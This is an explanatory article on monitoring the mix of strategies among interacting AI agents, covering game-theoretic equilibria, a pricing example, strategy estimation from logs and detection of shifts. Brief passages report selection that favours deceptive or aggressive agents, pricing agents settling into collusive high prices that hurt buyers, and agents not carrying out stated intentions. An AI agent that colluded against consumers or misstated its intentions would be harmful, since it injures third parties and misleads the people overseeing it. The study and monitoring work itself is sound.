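# Monitoring the mix of strategies in populations of interacting AI agents

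## Populations of AI agents as games: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that acts for a user with little supervision, for example by sending requests, placing bids, setting prices or making bookings. When many agents act for different users in one market or on one platform, each agent's success depends on how the others behave. The agents follow different strategies, and the share of the population using each strategy changes as users switch models, edit their instructions and copy what worked for others. The population can settle into a state that is bad for its members or for people outside it, even though no single user has a reason to change strategy. Monitoring the mix of strategies means tracking these shares over time in the hope of detecting a move towards a bad state early enough to prevent it. The methods come mostly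 from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, and from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through large populations.

### Many assistants, one service

Agents of this kind are already numerous enough to cause friction. *Thanks to AI assistants* (Gazetteer SF, 2026) reported that by December 2026 online businesses such as eBay were preparing policies to block them, and some users were finding ways around the blocks. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical encounter in which two personal assistants try to book the same room on the same date for different users. It also points out that perhaps no single party can see the state of the whole system, because different people and organisations control the agents.

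*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate-limited service as a motivating example. Many assistants send requests to one API, an interface through which programs use a remote service, and the provider slows everyone down when the total gets too high. Each assistant can make heavy use of the API for its user or hold back so that the service stays available. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to agree on a norm. They also decide too quickly and too often for users to approve each request, so users control only the general policy. The paper cites a similar real case, in which crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting sites knocked some of the sites offline.

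Agents that share a service can fail even when it has enough capacity to serve them in turn. On 15 April 2026 Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, started 11 coding agents at once on a single API key, and three of them failed with connection errors, although the service could have handled all 11 in sequence. They estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. Because one owner controlled all the agents, it was possible to impose a scheduler, and they built one. When every agent has a different owner, no user can impose a schedule on the rest. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) examines a harder case, in which agents must decide whether to try for a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they have.

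### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

A strategy is a rule that determines what an agent does after every history it may observe, whereas an action is a single move. Different strategies can produce the same actions. For example, one assistant may retry a rejected request immediately while another waits twice as long after each rejection, but their first requests look identical. The same ambiguity arises in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. If one player always cooperates and the other starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move, they will cooperate forever. Their strategies can be told apart only if one of them, or a third player, defects.

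An agent's payoff is what it gains from an interaction, given its own strategy and the others' strategies. A best response is a strategy that earns the highest payoff against the others' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium every agent is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing its strategy alone. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, measure the distance from equilibrium by regret, the most an agent could gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs, which is zero for every agent at an exact equilibrium.

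*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates all of these quantities. Each of 16 language-model agents had one job to finish before a deadline and a choice of two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained at the final decision. Server A, which had just recovered from a failure, could take six of them, and server B could take two. The agents saw a record of a successful request at A and a description of how A could recover. In all 24 runs of this test with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A, so six jobs finished and B was unused.

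If an agent's eight rivals all go to A, it has a 6 in 9 chance of success at A but is certain to succeed at B. Its best response is B, and choosing A gives it a regret of one third of a job, so nine requests at A is not an equilibrium. With seven agents at A and two at B, no agent gains by switching, which makes this split an equilibrium. An agent at A succeeds with probability 6/7 and would drop to 2/3 by moving, while an agent at B is certain to succeed and would drop to 3/4. This split also finishes eight jobs, the most possible. The agents missed it because they had identical prompts and no way to divide the servers among themselves. An equilibrium describes where incentives would lead agents that keep adjusting to one another, and a group that decides only once may reach a different outcome.

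Ezaki and colleagues also found that when they gave each agent in a group a different number, with no instruction on how to use it, two other models spread their requests and finished more jobs. How often the agents chose each server overall hardly changed, so an observer who only counted the pooled choices would have missed the improvement.

A large population is easier to describe by the share of agents using each strategy than by what each agent does. The list of these shares, which sum to one, is called the mix, or population state. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) defines a game as a function from the mix to the payoff of each strategy, and calls a mix a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use earns at least as much as any alternative. At equilibrium, the population can use a single strategy or several strategies that earn the same payoff.

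An equilibrium need not be good for the group. In a social dilemma, agents that each pursue their own interest produce a worse result for the group. The Public Goods Game, which Willis and colleagues use, is an example. Each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. Each player ends with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if everyone keeps. But in a group of n, a contributor gets back only 2/n of the unit contributed, which is half a unit among four players and about 0.03 among 64. Keeping is the best response whatever the others do, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. The overused API has much the same structure, with restraint as the contribution.

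In practice users choose a model, a program or an instruction, and the software then chooses each request or price. Game theorists call a game whose choices are whole strategies a meta-game, because it considers "complex strategies instead of atomic actions" (*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, 2018). *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) builds a meta-game for pricing software, in which a seller chooses a type of pretrained pricing policy and a rule for adapting it during play. The payoffs of a meta-game rarely follow from a formula, so researchers estimate them from simulation or recorded play and call the result an empirical game.

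### Hold and Undercut

A small invented meta-game shows what a monitor would look for. A marketplace repeatedly pairs sellers at random, and the two sellers in each pair compete for the same buyers. Each seller runs one of two pricing programs. Hold keeps prices high, and Undercut sets a price below the rival's. The table gives the average payoff, in arbitrary units, to a seller running the program on the left.

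| | Rival runs Hold | Rival runs Undercut |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 5 | 1 |
| Undercut | 4 | 2 |

Two agents that both play Hold share a lucrative market. If one plays Undercut against a rival playing Hold, it wins customers at thinner margins and earns 4, while the rival loses most of its sales and earns 1. Two agents that both play Undercut compete on price and earn 2 each.

Let x be the share of sellers running Hold. A seller meets a Hold rival with probability x and an Undercut rival with probability 1 − x. Hold therefore earns 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x on average, and Undercut earns 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x. Hold's advantage over Undercut is 2x − 1, which is negative below x = 0.5 and positive above it.

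A population in which every seller runs Hold is stable, and so is one in which every seller runs Undercut. If 2% of sellers in the all-Hold population switch to Undercut, they earn 3.96 while the rest earn 4.92, so they have good reason to switch back. If 2% of sellers in the all-Undercut population switch to Hold, they earn 1.08 while the rest earn 2.04. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes this kind of resistance to newcomers with an invasion barrier, the share of newcomers below which the incumbents still earn more. The barrier is 50% for both populations.

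At exactly 50% Hold, both programs earn 3, so this mix is also a Nash equilibrium, but any disturbance tips the population away from it. When 60% of sellers use Hold, it earns 3.4 and Undercut earns 3.2; at 40%, Hold earns 2.6 and Undercut 2.8. If sellers tend to move to the program that earns more, a market that starts above 50% Hold ends with all sellers on Hold, and one that starts below ends with all on Undercut. These two ranges are the basins of attraction of the two stable states, and 50% is the tipping point between them. A market at 45% Hold would normally drift back to undercutting. If a software vendor raised that share to 52% by making Hold the default for new customers, sellers would keep switching to Hold for its higher payoff until all of them used it, even if the vendor reversed the default the next day.

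Two features of the example matter for giving warnings. Near the threshold, the difference in payoffs is tiny, only 0.02 at 51% Hold, so incentives are weakest and the mix is likely to change most slowly just where its direction matters most. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If Undercut earned T against Hold instead of 4, and T stayed below 5, the threshold would be 1/(6 − T), so raising T from 4 to 4.5 would move it from 50% to 67% Hold. With T above 5, there would be no threshold, and all-Undercut would be the only stable state.

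For the sellers, the game is a mild social dilemma. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) lists the usual conditions, and the table meets them. Mutual Hold earns each seller more than mutual Undercut (5 against 2) and more than being the only one to hold (5 against 1), and its total is higher than a mixed pair's (10 against 5). There must also be some motive to defect. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) distinguishes greed, the temptation to exploit a cooperator, from fear of being exploited. The sellers have no greed motive, since Undercut earns 4 against a rival who holds and Hold earns 5. They do have a fear motive, since Undercut earns 2 against a rival who undercuts and Hold earns only 1. A dilemma with fear but no greed is a Stag Hunt, while a Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

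Sellers might well regard all-Undercut as the trap, because each earns 2 there and would earn 5 in all-Hold. The table doesn't include buyers, who are worse off in all-Hold. Those who still buy fund the sellers' extra profit through high prices, and those who stop buying lose out without any seller gaining. Luo and colleagues likewise describe the outcome that maximises sellers' joint profit as detrimental to consumers. A harmful equilibrium is a stable state that is much worse than another reachable state, either for the agents or for people affected by them. All-Hold is a harmful equilibrium when judged by its effect on buyers.

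### Selection among AI agents

These ideas also apply to fishing fleets and petrol stations. The case for special concern about AI rests on how the mix of agents changes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two layers of selection. First, training adjusts a model's parameters towards an objective. Then developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people use, copy or ban, which affects a population of agents much as survival and reproduction affect a population of organisms. Successful behaviour can therefore spread without anyone intending it. Competition may favour aggression or deception, for instance where developers keep the agents that outperform their rivals and discard the others. These changes can happen faster than biological evolution because people can quickly retrain, rewrite and duplicate software. Hammond and colleagues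 also warn of phase transitions, in which a small external change abruptly alters the behaviour of a whole system, and they list monitoring such dynamics among the open research problems.

Simulations give the concern some support. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Under the same selection process, populations of Claude agents kept cooperating at rates of around 80 to 90%, while GPT-4 populations began near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60%.

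Willis and colleagues studied larger groups by simulating 512 users, who each picked one of three models and told it to be either selfish or collective. Users could copy the choices of peers with higher payoffs. In groups of 64, the share of users choosing the collective instruction fell to between 9 and 19%, depending on the game. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), welfare fell to between 4 and 23% in these groups, compared with between 57 and 91% in groups of four. The simulated users could see one another's payoffs, had no brand loyalty and could switch freely, so copying was easier than it would be in real life. Willis and colleagues therefore present the result as showing the direction of selection, and make no claim about how soon a real population would get there.

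### The case for early warning

If payoffs push a population towards a harmful state, and the push becomes hard to reverse beyond some threshold, a warning before the threshold would be very useful. The argument that such a warning is possible consists of eight claims.

1. Observers can tell strategies apart and count them. In the pricing market they would have to separate Hold from Undercut even on days when both programs post the same price.
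2. They can tell real shifts in the mix from noise. If 45% of a large market runs Hold, a random sample of 100 sellers will still show a Hold majority about 13% of the time.
3. They can estimate the payoffs. An error of half a unit in one cell of the table, as above, can move the tipping point by 17 percentage points.
4. A solver, meaning a procedure that takes the payoff table and returns a mix or a ranking of strategies, finds where the population could settle.
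5. Observers can recognise which of these resting points are harmful, including those that harm people whose payoffs are not in the table.
6. A dynamic, a model of how agents change their strategies, gives the direction of travel. With two strategies the sign of the payoff difference is enough, so long as agents move towards what pays. With three or more, Sandholm shows, the path depends on how agents revise their choices, and the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over the average payoff, is only one possibility.
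7. Signals of an approaching tipping point come early enough to be of use, and they are reliable.
8. The signals stay reliable once people act on them. Sellers who learn that a regulator steps in at 48% Hold have a motive to make Hold look like something else.

One weak claim can undermine the others, even if they are strong. If each of the eight claims had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all eight hold would be only 43%. Some forms of warning need fewer claims. A monitor that tracks how quickly the shares recover after small disturbances needs no payoff table or solver, so it doesn't depend on claims 3 and 4. It would still need some other way to determine whether the state beyond the threshold is worse than the present one.

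## Identifying agents' strategies and counting them

The records of a market or a shared service contain actions, such as prices, bids and requests. To measure the mix of strategies, an observer has to infer the strategies behind these actions and decide what counts as one player.

### Actions, strategies, dispositions and models

Besides actions and strategies, an observer might count dispositions or models. A disposition is a general tendency, such as cooperating in 70% of rounds, and many strategies can produce the same disposition. A model is the software that an agent runs on. Agents running on the same model can follow different strategies if their instructions differ, and agents running on different models can follow the same strategy.

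A model's cooperation rate can change with the size of the payoffs, though researchers often report it as a fixed trait. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves, with all payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Rescaling leaves the best response in every situation unchanged, but the models' cooperation rates shifted substantially, often in opposite directions. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". In those games, a monitor that classified agents by their users' instructions would have mistaken the more cooperative agents for the less cooperative ones. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative.

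Even a complete record of an agent's actions may fit several strategies. Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's previous move, looks like always-cooperate until someone defects. So does grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then always defects. The table lists each strategy's moves against an opponent that defects only in round 2 (C for cooperate, D for defect).

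| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's move | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |

An observer can tell always-cooperate from tit-for-tat in round 3, but can't tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger until round 4, because the opponent has to defect and then return to cooperation. The marketplace with the Hold and Undercut programs has the same problem. As long as nobody undercuts, a program that always holds its price posts the same prices as one that would retaliate against undercutting, but the two would react very differently to the first few undercutters.

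### Estimating shares from a list of strategies

The strategy frequency estimation method comes from experimental economics. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2011) and Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) used it to work out which strategies people follow in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The researcher draws up a fixed list of candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them throughout, but makes the wrong move in any round with a small probability γ, the error rate. The researcher then finds the share of players following each strategy and the value of γ that together make the recorded moves most likely.

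Suppose strategy k prescribes the move that player i actually made in m out of T rounds. The probability of the player's record under that strategy is

P(i, k) = (1 − γ)^m × γ^(T − m).

If π(k) is the share of the population using strategy k, the overall probability of the player's record is the sum of π(k) × P(i, k) over all strategies on the list. The estimates of γ and the shares are the values that maximise the sum of the logs of these probabilities over all players, with the shares adding up to one.

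Suppose an agent played C, C, D, C, C against the opponent in the table, with the error rate fixed at 10%. Tit-for-tat matches all five moves, so the probability of this record under tit-for-tat is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Always-cooperate differs on one move, which gives 0.9^4 × 0.1, or about 0.066. Grim trigger differs on two (about 0.007), and always-defect differs on four (about 0.00009).

Suppose ten agents face this opponent. Seven retaliate once, as tit-for-tat prescribes, and three cooperate throughout. If tit-for-tat and always-cooperate are the only strategies on the list, and p is the share of tit-for-tat, the log-likelihood is 7 ln(1 + 8p) + 3 ln(9 − 8p), apart from a constant, and it peaks at p = 0.75. The estimate is higher than 70% because, at a 10% error rate, some tit-for-tat players would have mistakenly failed to retaliate. In real applications, the error rate is estimated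 too. Here nobody makes a mistake in the other four rounds, so a joint estimate would put the error rate at zero and the share at 70%. If the opponent had never defected, every value of p would fit the ten records equally well.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the approach on people who had stated their strategies in advance. Statistical analysis of their round-by-round choices recovered the strategies fairly well. Most of the chosen strategies were always-defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

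*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) was an early application of the method to language models. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3's play resembled grim trigger against almost every opponent. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled grim trigger against hostile opponents and always-cooperate once the opponent cooperated in more than about 60% of rounds. A single rule that tolerates some defections could produce both labels, so the apparent switch may only mean that the list of strategies lacked the right rule. The scores in this version of the method measure how closely a model's play resembles each strategy. They are not population shares and need not sum to one.

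*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a more recent test with a serious weakness, in which the estimated mix of strategies varied although the model stayed the same. In this laboratory experiment, 180 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against GPT-5.2 with no chat, one chat before each game, or a chat before every round. The estimated share of tit-for-tat in the model's play was 90% without chat, 47% with a single chat and 64% with repeated chat. Under the single chat, grim trigger accounted for another 43%. The researchers used the same dated version of the model in all three conditions, and it opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games in each. They attribute the differences to the histories the model encountered. People defected much more without chat, so 46.5% of rounds there followed a defection and could help to separate the strategies,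 compared with only about 16% with chat. A monitor comparing two markets in this way might report a 43-point difference in the share of tit-for-tat between identical populations of agents.

This weakness is worst in populations where everyone cooperates or everyone keeps prices high. A platform could create the missing histories by entering test agents that occasionally defect and then return to cooperation. A single informative round is strong evidence when agents are consistent. The estimated error rate was between 2 and 3% for GPT-5.2 and between 9 and 17% for the human players. At 3%, one such round favours the right strategy by about 32 to 1. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) extends the method so that error rates can differ between players, which suits a population that mixes careful and erratic agents.

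A high error rate can also mean that the list is missing a strategy. Suppose an agent in the example follows grim trigger and plays C, C, D, D, D, but grim trigger is not on the list. Tit-for-tat and always-defect each match three of its five moves, so the method would treat the agent as equally likely to be a forgiving reciprocator or an unconditional defector. Adding more candidates does not fully solve the problem. Anwar and Georgalos used six strategies although they knew of a list of 24, partly because short games do not contain enough information to estimate so many shares.

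Some newer methods allow for an uncertain answer. Han and colleagues compare each ten-round record with four textbook rules and return every rule that fits exactly, which may be several or none. A neural network then chooses among the rules that fit, or chooses on its own if none does. It identified 98.5% of simulated players correctly, and 93.6% in a test with a different level of random error, but all of those players followed one of the four rules. A language model may not, so the researchers describe its label as a resemblance. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a similar classifier and set aside its low-confidence predictions as possible signs of new behaviour. For a monitor, a rise in the number of records that fit no listed strategy may matter more than small changes in the shares of the listed ones.

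### Behavioural fingerprints

An observer who can run a strategy does not have to guess which one it is from a few games. Willis and colleagues had three models describe strategies in words and then write them as programs. They collected 9,216 programs across three games, under selfish or collective instructions, and tested how each program responds to every possible history of a short game.

The test game has four players and seven rounds. Before each move, a program learns how many of its three opponents cooperated in the previous round, a number from 0 to 3. There is one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 16 before the third and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461 across all seven rounds. Because a program may choose at random, the researchers ran it 30 times on each history and recorded how often it cooperated, which gave a fingerprint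 of 5,461 numbers between 0 and 1.

The fingerprints were compared using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of number lists varies most. The first direction accounted for 61.2% of the variation and roughly tracked how often a program cooperates. The second accounted for 9.2% and reflected whether it cooperates after its opponents did or after they did not. Along these two directions, the typical "collective" strategy of Claude and GPT in the Public Goods Game was close to the rule "cooperate if at least one opponent cooperated last round". Gemini's was closer to "cooperate only if all three did". Across all histories, the collective programs cooperated 68% of the time for Claude, 67% for GPT and 39% for Gemini. Two users who give the same instruction to different models may therefore get quite different strategies.

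A fingerprint depends on which histories it includes and how much each one counts. Three quarters of the 5,461 numbers concern the final round, because most of the possible histories end there. Gemini's selfish programs cooperated far more than the other models' selfish programs in every round except the last, but their average position along the first direction was similar. The early rounds matter, since groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish programs still achieved good welfare in the Public Goods Game. Weighting each history by how often it occurs would help, but the weights would change whenever the mix of strategies did. Testing every history is also impractical for longer games, since the 20-round games used elsewhere in the study would require about 367 billion numbers even with four players.

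A much smaller fingerprint, which requires only logs, records how often an agent cooperates after each outcome of the previous round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found lasting differences in these rates between companies' models across seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with nearly 32,000 model decisions. Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where it greatly reduced their scores, and Claude was the most likely to restore cooperation after being exploited.

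Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, calculated two such numbers for 25 models, four of which illustrate the range.

| Model | Cooperation after the opponent cooperated | Cooperation after the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

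Affonso describes Claude Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat and Gemini 3 Flash as a "grudge-holder" consistent with grim trigger, because Gemini almost never cooperated right after its opponent defected. But tit-for-tat never does so either. Grim trigger differs in that it keeps defecting after the opponent resumes cooperating, and these two numbers don't isolate that case. They are more convincing for GPT-5 Nano, which defected whatever its opponent did, and for Llama 3.3, which cooperated more with opponents that had just defected.

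Two numbers also leave out the round in which a move takes place. In ten-round games whose length the players knew, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Few markets have a last round that is announced in advance, and an observer who saw only the first nine rounds of these games would have had no evidence of the difference between the two models.

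### Grouping logged behaviour without a list

Clustering sorts similar records into groups without a fixed list of strategies. An analyst divides the logs into units, describes each unit by a set of numbers, and uses an algorithm to group units with similar numbers. Someone then inspects the groups, names them and counts their members. This approach can reveal unexpected kinds of behaviour if the chosen numbers capture them.

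The strategies that can be counted depend on the unit being grouped. *Taxi* (2026) groups the individual steps in agents' logs and can assign a step to a group without calling a language model, which keeps the cost down at scale. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) groups 126 pairings of a model with an agent framework, the software that surrounds the model and connects it to its tools. It uses each pairing's median behaviour over hundreds of programming tasks because a single run is too noisy. The framework alone was a poor label, since in one framework weak models stopped after a few steps while strong models explored for more than 40 turns. However, the median might not describe either strategy if a pairing's runs were split evenly between two.

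Most of this work concerns agents that do tasks alone. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) assembled 345,667 logs from 21 benchmarks but excluded runs with several agents. Clustering such data could separate cautious programming agents from hasty ones without showing which agents retaliate against a price cut. Clustering also can't distinguish strategies that differ only in situations missing from the logs. If nobody in a market undercuts, for example, agents that would hold their price whatever others did end up in the same group as agents that would retaliate against a cut.

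The text that agents write is another possible source of evidence about their strategies. Affonso computed word frequencies for 41,520 pieces of models' reasoning about games and checked whether the models grouped by provider. Anthropic's models were close together, while OpenAI's were so scattered that each was closer to another provider's centre than to its own. The overall separation was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separate groups. Word frequencies are a crude measure, and agents that write similarly may still act differently.

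Asking agents what they intend to do has similar limits. Anwar and Georgalos compared chat messages with the moves that followed. Players who announced conditional cooperation followed through in at least 94% of cases, but players carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine the human players and the model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared models' stated beliefs about hidden facts of a game, such as an opponent's strategy, with beliefs decoded from the models' internal states. The stated beliefs were less accurate in four of five tests, and the models often failed to choose the best action given either set of beliefs. An agent's truthful answer could therefore still be a poor prediction of its next move.

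### Strategies that change during play

Counting becomes harder if an agent changes its strategy partway through a record, though much apparent change is a fixed strategy responding to events. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) follows two agents in a Cournot game, in which each chooses how much to produce and more output from either lowers the price for both. A parameter θ is 0 for an agent that maximises only its own profit and 1 at the quantities that are best for the pair. Both agents start with a quantity of 5 and a θ of 0. In round 2 one agent cuts its quantity to 4, which raises its θ to 0.4. The other follows in the next round, and by round 5 both choose 3.75 and have a θ of 1. Someone who counted dispositions would see two selfish agents become two cooperative ones. But a fixed rule such as "start at 5, and match any reduction by the rival" would account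 for much of the second agent's shift without a change of strategy.

Other changes come from the software around the model. When Fontana and colleagues matched Llama 2 with an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within five to ten rounds. It kept defecting if its prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but with the full history of the game it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. Changing a memory setting may therefore change an agent's strategy even if the model and instructions stay the same.

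An estimate of an agent's strategy from a long record averages over any changes in the agent, while an estimate from a short record has few informative rounds to draw on. A practical approach is to count each combination of model version, instructions, framework and memory settings as one unit, and to start a new record whenever any of the four changes. However, outsiders rarely see all four, and even an agent's owner may not know the exact model version.

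### Who is the player?

Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Is Really Playing?* that the real strategic actor may be the model's provider, rather than each agent, as assumed so far. In their theory, a few providers guide a large population of clients, who follow instructions and meet at random. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients.

One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5. Independent players would all defect, because defection is better whatever the other player does. But if one provider guides 90% of the clients and another guides 10%, the only equilibrium is for all of the large provider's clients to cooperate and all of the small provider's clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly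 meet each other, so telling them to defect would mainly hurt them. They lose 2.3 each on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5), while the small provider's clients lose 0.4 (0.1 × 4).

A head count would correctly show 90% cooperation here. An analyst who assumed the agents were independent would then expect defection to spread, because every cooperator could gain by switching. But if the providers decide, the mix is already stable. The effective number of players is about 1.2, using a common measure of concentration, one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Sampling more agents would not raise that number, because a thousand agents on one model all follow the same policy.

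Shared guidance changes the possible equilibria only if a provider advises more than one side of the same interaction. If one model advised only buyers and another only sellers, the equilibrium outcomes would be the same as for independent players. The theory also assumes that the providers' shares stay fixed, but in the example, users of the large provider lose almost six times as much as users of the small one and have good reason to leave. Their leaving would bring back selection at the level of users.

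Shaki and colleagues present their model as a possible future, not as a description of current systems, which mostly aim to help each user separately. Agents on the same model can act as a block even without a common aim. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose server A. This gave the group a worse result than a split would have, and nobody had optimised for the group. An observer should therefore treat agents on one model as correlated but not assume that their provider coordinates them for the common good.

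The theory also shows why pooled actions may not reveal who has changed. Suppose three providers each guide 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of two others, and 1% too many clients in one role take an unexpected action. Any of the three providers could be responsible. Shaki and colleagues prove that providers can still sustain cooperation by taking turns making random test moves. Because the providers' shares are known, everyone can calculate the largest change that the provider under test could cause alone, and any bigger change must involve someone else. An outside monitor could use the same reasoning if it knew how many agents each provider guides.

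### When one update moves many agents

If many agents run on the same model, an update by its vendor can change all of them in a day. In Affonso's tests of Prisoner's Dilemmas and similar games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The still smaller GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3.

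Affonso's figures imply that a business moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from about 50% to 94% of moves, slightly less than double, and cooperation fall by a factor of eight. Affonso writes that the new agent would defect 33 times more often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. Not every newer OpenAI model defected this often, as the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The differences are large enough to matter, but they come from stylised games and may not carry over to agents with detailed business instructions.

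The Hold and Undercut market, where the tipping point is at 50% Hold, illustrates the possible effect. Suppose 30% of sellers use agents built on one model, and half of these run Hold. Among the other sellers, 60% run Hold, so the share across the whole market is 57%, which is safely above the tipping point for the sellers. If an update reduced the Hold share in the first group from 50% to 6%, the total would fall to about 44%. The market would cross the tipping point in one step, even though no seller had copied a rival or changed an instruction.

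Counting product names would not detect this event, because the sellers would still be using the same service. Counting model versions would detect it, and could provide advance warning if the vendor announced the update and someone tested the new version beforehand. Some developers use a dated version of a model that stays the same, as Anwar and Georgalos did to keep their experiment consistent, and their agents would change later or not at all.

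### Counting agents, trades or money

A strategy's share of the population can be measured by agents, transactions or money, and these shares can differ widely. In a market of 100 sellers, for example, suppose ten large sellers make 60% of all sales and run Undercut. The other 90 split the remaining 40% equally, with 60 running Hold and 30 running Undercut. Hold's share is then 60% by number of sellers but only 27% by sales.

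The right figure depends on its purpose. In the formula for Hold's advantage, 2x − 1, the share x is the probability that a seller's rival runs Hold. If sellers meet with equal probability, x is 0.6 and Hold earns 0.2 more than Undercut. If sellers meet rivals in proportion to the rivals' sales, x is 0.27 and Hold earns about 0.47 less. The two counts therefore predict opposite changes in Hold's share. Harm to buyers depends mostly on the share of sales made at high prices. The rate at which strategies spread by copying depends more on the number of independent decision-makers, so a company that runs a thousand agents under one policy should count once in estimates of that rate.

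Online advertising shows how far these numbers can diverge. Shaki and colleagues point out that advertisers usually set budgets and goals and leave individual bids to a buying platform. Such a platform may take part in hundreds of billions of auctions a day, and a few platforms handle most of the spending. One platform may even bid for several advertisers that want the same slot. Counting advertisers would therefore suggest a much larger population than weighting each bidding policy by the money behind it, which would leave only a handful of players.

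Wealth adds information that trading volume lacks. A rich agent that rarely trades barely affects today's average price, but it can outbid others when a scarce item appears and survive losses that would force a poorer agent to change its strategy. Weighting strategies by wealth therefore helps show which ones could survive a price war. It can also mislead, because a large balance that its owner never risks doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Agents, unlike shops or people, are easy to duplicate, so a raw count of accounts is the easiest of these measures to inflate.

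## Detecting and explaining shifts in live data

To give early warning of a shift in the mix, an observer has to compare counts made at different times and decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The cause matters too, because some shifts continue by themselves and others stop. Researchers have tried to detect and explain shifts in prices at petrol stations and in online shops, and in 2026 in activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

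### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Retailers rarely disclose which pricing software they use, so outsiders have to infer a change of strategy from the prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did this for German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017.

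*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which summarises a study they wrote with two co-authors, lists four markers of pricing software: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to rivals' price changes, the response to changes in the crude oil price, and the response to changes in the local weather. For each marker at each station, the researchers looked for a structural break, a date when behaviour changes and stays changed. They tested every candidate week and chose the one with the highest F-statistic, which measures how much better a model fits the data when it allows behaviour to differ before and after that week. They classed a station as an adopter if the chosen weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition.

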